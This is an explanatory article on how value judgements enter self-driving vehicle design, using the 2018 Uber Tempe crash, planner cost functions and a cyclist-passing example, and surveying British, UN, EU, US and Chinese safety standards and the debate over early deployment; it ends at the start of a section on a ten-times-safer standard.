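# Ethical decisions and the standard of safety for self-driving vehicles

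## Where do values enter the decisions of a driving system?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within stated limits and without human supervision. The engineers who build an ADS must decide in advance how it will behave around other people, including how much room it leaves a cyclist, how hard it brakes, and how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before it brakes. Many of these choices determine how much danger each person bears, although most look like technical settings.

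A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, revealed one such setting. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The SUV was traveling at 39 mph. A test operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

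### Levels of automation and operating limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system drives and the human may look away, but has to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its operating limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The safety of a self-driving vehicle becomes a separate question from Level 3 upward, because no human has to watch the road while the system drives.

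A system's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the roads, places, speeds and weather for which they designed it. Uber's software would engage only on routes the company had already mapped. The company also ruled out highways, speeds above 45 mph, and heavy rain or snow, but it allowed testing in the dark. The test car was hard to classify under the SAE scheme because Uber built the system to do all the driving on those routes but relied on an employee to catch its mistakes.

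### Perception, prediction and planning

Driving software of this kind repeats three stages many times a second. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position and a class. Uber's classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". Prediction then estimates where each object will go. Uber's system based this estimate on a typical goal for the object's class and on the object's earlier positions. Planning uses these predictions to choose the vehicle's next path and speed.

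In Tempe, errors in perception led to errors in prediction. Radar first registered Herzberg as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the software repeatedly switched her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and it discarded her past positions at each switch. Without them it could not extrapolate her motion, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane as a car or bicycle would. It did not predict that she would be even partly in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

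The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a correct label would have been of limited help, because Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross the road. The system could still infer such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it tracked and labelled them consistently. It therefore gave less protection to people who broke a crossing rule than to people who followed it. Perhaps nobody at Uber intended this, but the company almost certainly knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators to look out for them, and operators told NTSB investigators that they encountered them during tests.

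### One second of delay

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software placed Herzberg directly in the SUV's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. Uber classed this as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (71 percent of the acceleration of gravity) or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software waited one second without braking, a delay Uber called "action suppression", while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm alerted her that it had begun.

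After the one-second period, the car would brake up to the permitted limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist and the car makes a violent manoeuvre. The worry was fair. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Those counts do not establish that needless braking was the cause, but they do indicate that a car stopping without reason endangers the people in it and the people behind. Waiting a second protects them but increases the danger to whoever is in front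 of the car when the hazard is real.

A little algebra separates the technical part of this choice from the rest. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the harm of failing to brake for a real one, and *F* the harm of braking hard for a false one. If braking prevents the harm, it is the better bet whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

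If missing a pedestrian is a hundred times as bad as making a needless emergency stop, the car should brake once the probability of a real hazard passes about 1 percent. Better sensors can improve the estimate of that probability, but they can't determine how much worse a miss is than a needless stop. That ratio is a judgement about how much danger to one group is worth accepting to spare another. A fixed one-second wait before braking implies a ratio, whether or not anyone at the company worked it out.

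The one-second wait was only one of several settings that limited braking. Uber also capped jerk, the rate at which braking force could build up, at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained before impact. Even without the wait, the car could have slowed by only about 8 mph in that time, according to a rough calculation that starts with the brakes off. Uber later raised the cap to 20, which gives about 16 mph by the same calculation.

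The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the delay, as the probable cause of the crash that killed Herzberg. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but found that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk to the public. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfectly working sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and hit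 her at under 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe. The company reported no rise in false alarms, which is some evidence that the original trade-off was a poor one. But Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms may be rarer and certainly matter less.

### What the planner weighs

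Emergencies are a small part of driving. Most of the time the planner is choosing among several acceptable ways to proceed, and a published design makes the choice easy to inspect. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many trajectories at each time step, a trajectory being a candidate path together with the speed at each point along it. The planner gives each one a cost and carries out the cheapest. In ordinary conditions the cost of a trajectory *u* is

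*J*(*u*) = *J*<sub>risk</sub>(*u*) + *J*<sub>comfort</sub>(*u*) + *J*<sub>mobility</sub>(*u*).

Mobility means reaching the destination quickly. Comfort depends on acceleration and jerk, which Uber capped. Engineers set weights that determine how much each term counts. The weights have no natural values, because a few seconds of a passenger's time and a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a cyclist's leg have no common unit. If no trajectory meets the planner's safety conditions, the planner uses only risk to choose between trajectories. Nobody can set the tolerated risk at zero, because the car would then never set off. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

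Risk here has an exact meaning, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

*R* = *p* × *H*.

The probability comes mainly from uncertainty about where other people will go. For harm, Geisslinger and colleagues use a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury) and estimate the value from the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle between them and the area of impact. The first step is to work out how abruptly a collision would change each party's velocity. For party A, colliding with party B,

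Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Take a car of 2,000 kg at 15 metres per second (34 mph) that runs into a cyclist of 90 kg, bicycle included, who is riding the same way at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by 9.6 metres per second and the car's by 0.4. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts the change in velocity into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for those without a vehicle body around them.

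Even this definition involves value judgments that physics cannot settle. Multiplying probability by harm treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst injury as equal to a one-in-ten chance of an injury a hundredth as bad, and many people would disagree. Geisslinger and colleagues also chose to leave age and gender out of the harm estimate, to ignore property damage, and not to rank death against lifelong disability.

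### Passing a cyclist

Even an everyday manoeuvre can shift risk from one person to another. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist's outer elbow is one metre from the kerb, and both cars are 1.9 metres wide. If the oncoming car is in the middle of its lane, the gap between it and the cyclist's elbow is 3.3 metres. A self-driving car passing through that gap would have 1.4 metres of clearance to divide between its two sides.

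No lateral position is best for everyone, because a car that moves towards the centre line gives the cyclist more room and the oncoming car equally less. It becomes less likely to clip the cyclist but more likely to hit the other car head-on, which endangers the people in both cars. They have seat belts and a steel body around them, which the cyclist lacks, but a head-on collision between equal cars each travelling at 15 metres per second changes each car's velocity by 15 metres per second, considerably more than the cyclist's 9.6.

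Speed involves a similar trade-off. If the cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second and the car needs to gain 30 metres to pull out, pass and pull in again, the pass takes 3 seconds at 15 metres per second and 6 seconds at 10. The slower pass halves the impact speed if the car hits the cyclist, but it keeps the car near the centre line for twice as long. If the oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the slower pass also needs about 150 metres of clear road instead of 90.

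With 1.4 metres to spare, a careful driver would probably stay behind the cyclist until the other car had gone by. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues also waits, if it can, when overtaking would exceed a preset maximum risk. But waiting delays the passenger, and a driver stuck behind may try a riskier overtake. Nobody has to be hurt in this scene, unlike in a crash dilemma, where every available action harms someone.

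Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a related case to 18 specialists in automated driving. Here the opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line forbade crossing into it, and the passenger was due at an important meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first. They were flexible about the line, depending on the circumstances, and also weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Because the sample was small and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and referrals, it can show which considerations are relevant but hardly how much weight each deserves. Suryana and colleagues also note that a human driver decides afresh each time, whereas a manufacturer has to encode the trade-off across all its vehicles. A choice about ten centimetres, applied across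 a fleet that passes millions of cyclists, is closer to a traffic policy than to one driver's habit, and some of its effects will show up in casualty figures.

### How good, how shared, and who can check

People often conflate three questions about self-driving vehicles that need different evidence: how good the driving must be overall, how the remaining risk should be distributed among different people, and who can verify the answers to the first two.

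The usual starting point for the overall standard is the death rate on roads with human drivers. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimated 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Great Britain's rate is about half as high, so "as safe as a human driver" is a much stricter standard there. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives 1,602 deaths in 2024, or 0.47 per 100 million vehicle miles, and its *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional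 estimates* gives a rate of 0.46 for the year to June 2025.

Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) points out that the average American fatality rate includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. It cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who estimates that unimpaired American drivers drive roughly 200 million miles for each death. A system that only matched the average could therefore be about twice as deadly as a sober and attentive driver.

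Total road deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. In *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, the motoring journalist Potter reports that US road deaths fell by 6.7 percent in 2025, while deaths of cyclists rose by 4 percent to 1,148. More cycling might account for part of the rise. Still, a self-driving fleet could produce the same pattern if its cars kept slightly closer to the centre of their lanes, and the overall death rate would not show it.

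Verification was also the weak point in Tempe. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019), but this claim came from Uber's own simulation of its system. The NTSB found that federal guidance at the time gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving road tests before they began.

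## Which human driver does the law take as the standard?

Since the crash in Tempe, governments have begun to specify what a driving system must achieve before it may drive without a human in charge. Most compare the system with a human driver, but they do not all use the same kind of driver, and a system that outperforms one kind can fall well short of another.

### Five candidate standards

The lowest standard in common use is the average driver, whose rate is all the harm on the roads divided by all the miles people drive, impaired or not. The American rate for 2025 is one death for every 91 million miles, while Koopman's figure for unimpaired drivers is one for every 200 million. A driving system with one death for every 150 million miles would have about 40 percent fewer deaths per mile than the average driver, but a third more than the unimpaired driver.

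The careful and competent driver is a skilled, attentive and unimpaired human, so this standard is higher than the average driver. Because it describes conduct, an investigator can apply it to a single crash by asking what such a driver would have done. The NTSB came close to doing this in its Tempe investigation, when it found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her less hard. A comparison with the average driver requires data from many millions of miles, so it cannot be used to judge a single crash.

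A driver who never causes a crash is the strictest benchmark in one respect, because a single at-fault crash is enough to fail it. But this benchmark leaves out every crash that is somebody else's fault, including those a careful driver would have anticipated. How hard it is to meet also depends on the distance driven. Most people cause no crash in a given year, but a large fleet drives farther in a month than any human does in a lifetime.

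The standard of positive risk balance, a phrase that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used in 2017, requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Whether a system meets the standard therefore depends on whose driving it replaces. Over a billion miles, the imaginary system above would have between six and seven deaths. The balance is clearly positive if it replaces average American drivers, who would have had 11, but negative if it replaces sober, alert taxi drivers, who would have had five. It is also negative if the system replaces average drivers for only half of the billion miles and the rest are trips that nobody would otherwise have driven, because the replaced driving would have caused only five or six deaths.

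The usual test in vehicle safety engineering is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable. This test does not compare the vehicle with a human driver. It can be stricter than one that does, because a regulator may refuse to tolerate a particular fault however good the vehicle's overall record is. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled thousands of cars over a software fault that could let them drive onto flooded roads. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 over a fault that could take them into closed freeway construction zones. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, describes both recalls in an article about a study that found Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers.

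### Britain's three options and two aims

Great Britain has worked through most of these options in public. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the law on automated vehicles over four years and considered three standards:

1. the safety of a competent and careful driver
2. the safety of a driver who never causes an at-fault accident
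3. better overall safety than the average driver achieves.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions' consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions divided beyond that, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper that retraces this history. In their joint report of January 2022, the Commissions recommended that the law require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a safety standard. The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard. When it consulted on that choice, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that meeting it would reduce collisions, and many asked what a competent and careful driver was.

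The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the minister to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. One is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver (the Act's wording is "equivalent to, or higher than"). The other is that British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

The aim for the whole country is a form of positive risk balance, and a fleet could meet that aim but miss the careful-driver aim, or the reverse. If cheap driverless taxis drew passengers away from trains, total road deaths could rise even if every car matched a careful driver. A fleet that drove only slightly better than the average person would miss the careful-driver aim, but it could reduce deaths if most of its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk.

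The statement has two legal uses. The minister must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle passes the "self-driving test", meaning that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The minister must also assess each year how well the whole fleet's performance fits the statement. A statement written mainly for the first use has to work before much crash data exists, which explains a good deal about the draft.

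### The draft principles of June 2026

The department published its draft on 17 June 2026. In summary, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road
2. stay under control at all times, including in unexpected events
3. predict and detect hazards, and respond to them in good time
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly
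6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. detect emergency services and respond safely to their instructions
9. drive itself only within the limits for which its makers designed it
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

Most of these principles would also suit a human learner. The exceptions are Principles 9 and 10, which the department added because a driving system has operating limits and may have been trained to drive in another country.

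Principle 6, on the distribution of risk, is worded more weakly than the argument for it. In the consultation paper, the department argues that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. If deaths among car occupants fell by half while deaths among cyclists rose by 2 percent, the result would be unacceptable under the department's argument but might be allowed under the principle.

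The law firm Stewarts also found the language too soft. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the firm asked for a duty to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft describes vehicles as "seeking" to minimise it. The firm also objected to Principle 7's phrase "being considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others, because a careful and competent driver owes them more than consideration.

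The explanatory text to Principle 10 comes closest to defining the human benchmark. When a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, its data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be "sufficiently representative" of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules. Showing that a vehicle is safer than the general driving population of Phoenix would therefore not be enough. The text doesn't require the drivers used for comparison to be skilful, although the standard's name includes competence.

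### Why "equivalent to" and not "higher than"

The Act would have allowed a standard above the careful and competent driver, but the department chose "equivalent to" that driver as the minimum, for several reasons. Careful and competent driving is already better than average driving, so cars that achieve it should make the roads safer. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and the behaviours respondents suggested for one largely overlapped with those they suggested for careful and competent driving. The UN's new regulation on automated driving also uses the careful and competent driver, so a stricter British rule would put extra demands on developers. It would also slow authorisation and delay any safety benefit from the cars.

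The reason about definitions is weak because it applies to the chosen standard as well. The department concedes that its 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Alignment with the UN is a better reason, at least for a country that wants foreign manufacturers to bring their cars. The strength of the point about delay depends on how much safer the early cars are than the drivers they would replace.

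The department's summary of responses to the call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), covers 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology companies. No disability group took part. Several respondents thought that any comparison with human drivers, particularly average ones, would entrench an unambitious standard, and they pointed to the stricter scrutiny of railways and aviation. Some preferred to ask before deployment whether a company had followed good design, testing and safety engineering practice, and to compare the cars with humans only once they had a record on the road.

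Some respondents also objected to replacing the human driver with "absence of unreasonable risk", because they found the phrase too vague to apply. They warned that it might conflict with the Act's references to driving that is "acceptably safe".

### Why behaviours and not a number

Some respondents asked for a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest few percent of them. The department declined, mainly because checking whether a fleet met such a target would take more driving than early fleets can do. Suppose a pilot fleet of 100 cars covers 5 million miles a year. At Britain's rate of 0.47 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, human drivers covering the same distance each year would have one death about every 43 years, so five years without a death would show very little about the fleet's death rate.

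Injuries and minor collisions are far more common than deaths, so a target based on them could be tested over fewer miles. The department's other objections still apply. Safety varies between types of road, local data is limited, and problems with data collection in some police forces have made regional comparisons unreliable. A collision count also comes too late for a minister deciding whether to allow the cars on the road.

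A standard based on behaviour avoids these problems because an examiner can test behaviour in advance. It also matches how people think about driving. Participants in workshops that the department commissioned described careful and competent driving by what drivers do, rather than by how seldom they crash. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone with the proficiency required to begin training as a driving examiner. British agencies have adapted their own examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles.

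The department then assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but unproven. Tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of, and a system may fail in others. Uber's engineers had not programmed their car to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, so a test with pedestrians on crosswalks could have missed the fault that contributed to the crash in Tempe. Annual monitoring is meant to catch such failures, but only after the cars are in use.

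### After the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027. Industry bodies mostly approved of the draft. A day after the consultation closed, the transport technology association ITS UK called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The technology trade association techUK backed the standard, the narrow scope and the use of behaviours rather than numbers. It also asked, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, for further guidance and for the principles to be applied flexibly, with classes of behaviour judged in context.

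That last request matters because guidance will determine how much a car may deviate from a principle before it fails, and a flexible reading could make the standard lower in practice than it is on paper. The statement does not cover cyber security or the handover of control back to a human, because the department plans to deal with them elsewhere in the framework.

By October the department still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The timetable for the rest of the framework has slipped a little. On 24 September, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicted that the next consultation would come very soon, but techUK later expected it around the turn of the year.

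### The UN regulation

The international standard that influenced the British draft comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. It has produced two texts on a shared technical foundation, which cover systems from SAE Level 3 upward. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains why there are two:

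| | UN Regulation | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | the EU, Japan, South Korea | the United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | binds the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals | a template that each country may put into its own law |

The UN Regulation states, as a "general concept", that a driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer has to meet both a human comparison and an absolute test. Manufacturers show that they meet them mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and much less through fixed tests with a pass mark.

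The global rules for self-driving cars will enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, six months after that notification unless more than a fifth of the countries object. News reports gave the impression that the rules were final in June. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives 24 June as the date of adoption and January 2027 as the start, while UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month.

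The regulation may well take effect before governments agree on what its human benchmark means. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed explanatory text that would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the careful and competent standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the proposal accepted different methods, including a reference driver model, which simulates a careful driver's response to a traffic conflict, and a list of behaviours. These methods could produce different results for the same car. For example, a car might satisfy an examiner and still brake later than the simulated driver would. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) show that the full guidance document is due for possible adoption in March 2027.

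### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. As first published, it gave an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but let manufacturers justify other measures. How strict this figure is depends on average speed. At 30 mph, it equals one death in 300 million miles, which is better than Britain's average of one in about 213 million. At 15 mph, a more likely average for a city taxi, it is one in 150 million.

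EU authorities must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, so a manufacturer has to meet a safety standard before the first sale. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to this approval system soon after the Regulation's adoption.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. It requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives the highest priority to protecting human life. This requirement specifies what the system must protect but not how often it may fail.

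### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, but those standards do not yet cover how a driving system drives. The law's general test is "unreasonable risk", which is part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety, as the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) explained in comments to the government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly decides what is unreasonable when it investigates defects, after the cars are already on the road.

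States can add their own requirements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023.

The UN's global technical regulation does not become American law just because the United States supports it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the 1998 Agreement should begin a process to add some or all of an adopted regulation to its own rules, and may explain in writing why it cannot. Consumer Reports told the agency that the comparison with a competent and careful driver would be insufficient without objective criteria. Manufacturers would need such criteria to certify compliance, and NHTSA would need them to check it.

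A federal standard for driving behaviour is at an early stage. The federal regulatory agenda lists a planned rulemaking on the performance of driving systems, which would begin by asking the public how to assess that performance. NHTSA expects to develop a set of behavioural competencies, objective and repeatable tests to assess them, and measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes.

In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flares and traffic cones. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. A careful driver would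 pull over for an ambulance, but a standard based only on crash rates would miss many of these failures because they injure nobody.

NHTSA has moved faster on equipment. On 23 October 2026 it proposed to ease some lighting requirements for automated vehicles, drop some requirements for manual controls, and standardise the optional cyan lamps that show a car can drive itself. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) also lists a 1–2 December workshop on regulating driving systems.

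### China

China helped to draft the global technical regulation and is writing additional mandatory national standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these will contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stronger rules on training users, to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a German-language article on the state-run site China.org.cn, reports that the drafting was complete by late June 2026 and the text was going through approval. The standard is to include minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation and standardised test scenarios. That suggests more reliance on fixed tests than in the UN texts. Fixed tests are easier to apply than a "general concept" and easier for manufacturers to design cars around.

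### What "careful and competent" leaves open

The British draft and the UN texts both use the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard, and the UN texts and American law both treat unreasonable risk as unacceptable. Neither phrase has a defined threshold. Regulators decide how much risk is unreasonable, often after something has gone wrong. In the British and UN texts, much of the meaning of careful and competent driving depends on guidance that governments have yet to finish.

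The standard doesn't specify whether a car must match the careful driver in every kind of situation or only on balance. A driving system might be far safer than a careful driver on a clear dual carriageway but somewhat worse at noticing a cyclist at dusk. Its overall record could still be better than the driver's, in which case it would pass if a regulator judged the total but fail if the regulator judged each situation separately. Principle 6 of the British draft limits how far gains for one group can offset losses for another, but only when the losses are disproportionate.

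It is also unclear how many human limitations the imagined driver should have. A careful person at night sees about as far as the headlights reach, while radar and lidar do not depend on headlights. If a car detects a pedestrian two seconds before any human could but starts braking only when a careful human would have, it matches the human driver's level of safety even if it hits a pedestrian it could have avoided by braking sooner.

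## Is matching a careful human driver enough?

A car that only matches a careful driver will still kill some people, including a few its sensors could have helped it avoid. Road safety researchers and campaigners disagree about whether regulators should accept this. Some would allow driving systems onto the roads earlier, once they are slightly better than the average driver, because human drivers keep killing people while regulators hold the cars back. Others want the cars to be ten times safer than people before companies deploy them at scale. Still others think that no average safety standard, however strict, is enough by itself.

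### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institution, made the best-known case for early deployment in 2017. Their report *The Enemy of Good* compares letting consumers use automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

Their model adds up road deaths year by year, in a future with automated vehicles and in one without. The user has to supply the important quantities: how fast total driving grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when and how widely people adopt automated vehicles, how much extra travel these cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether companies can upgrade those already sold. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict any of these. If the vehicles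 don't change how much people travel, the core of such a calculation is

*L* = *D* × *s* × *r*,

where *L* is the number of lives saved in a year, *D* the number of deaths there would be without the vehicles, *s* the share of all miles that they drive, and *r* the fraction by which they cut the death rate.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared early and late deployment of self-driving cars across 500 scenarios. Early deployment saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and over the long term in all of them. In one example, Americans can buy cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, drive 80 percent of all miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect,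 the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years rather than 40 but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

Very little of that difference comes from the first cars being safer than people. If human drivers alone would kill 40,000 people a year, cars that drive 5 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer would save 200 lives a year, while cars that drive 80 percent of the miles and are 90 percent safer would save 28,800. So the case for early deployment depends on whether releasing mediocre cars brings good ones into wide use sooner.

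Kalra and Groves thought widespread deployment would make self-driving cars safer sooner, because driving software improves with experience of varied roads and weather, and a large fleet gains experience faster. They accepted that waiting might do little harm if safety could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. It looks less implausible now, because Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to the transport writer Andrew Miller's article *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026). That distance is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. If the company's figures are right, one fleet made most of the improvement while it was still tiny. But waiting still did harm, because human drivers killed more than 35,000 Americans in each year that this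 took.

The usual reply to the argument for early deployment is that a bad crash could set the technology back. Kalra herself said that a backlash might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, and that the right threshold probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The figures above support her, since a backlash that delayed the mature fleet by one year would lead to 28,800 more deaths, as many as the early fleet would prevent in 144 years. So far, the reaction to serious failures has been narrower. California suspended Cruise's permit in 2023, but Waymo kept expanding. A fault that killed people in several cities at once might provoke a harsher response.

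Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the RAND analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). He pointed out that there was no agreed way to compare the vehicles with human drivers. This is a serious problem for a 10 percent threshold, because a fleet would have to drive tens of billions of miles to distinguish such a small difference in death rates from chance. When RAND published the report, it disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

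A more basic problem with counting lives over decades is that it can justify releasing cars that drive worse than people. Kalra and Groves set their lowest threshold at 10 percent better than people, but their arithmetic doesn't depend on the first cars being better. Cars that were 10 percent worse would cause 200 more deaths a year if they drove 5 percent of all miles, yet releasing them would save lives overall if it brought the mature fleet forward by even a few months. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe such a policy as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. Koopman is the safety researcher whose estimate for unimpaired drivers appeared earlier, and Widen is a law professor. Most people would want a better reason than a forecast before accepting the added risk of having these cars tested on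 their street.

### The proposal for ten times safer

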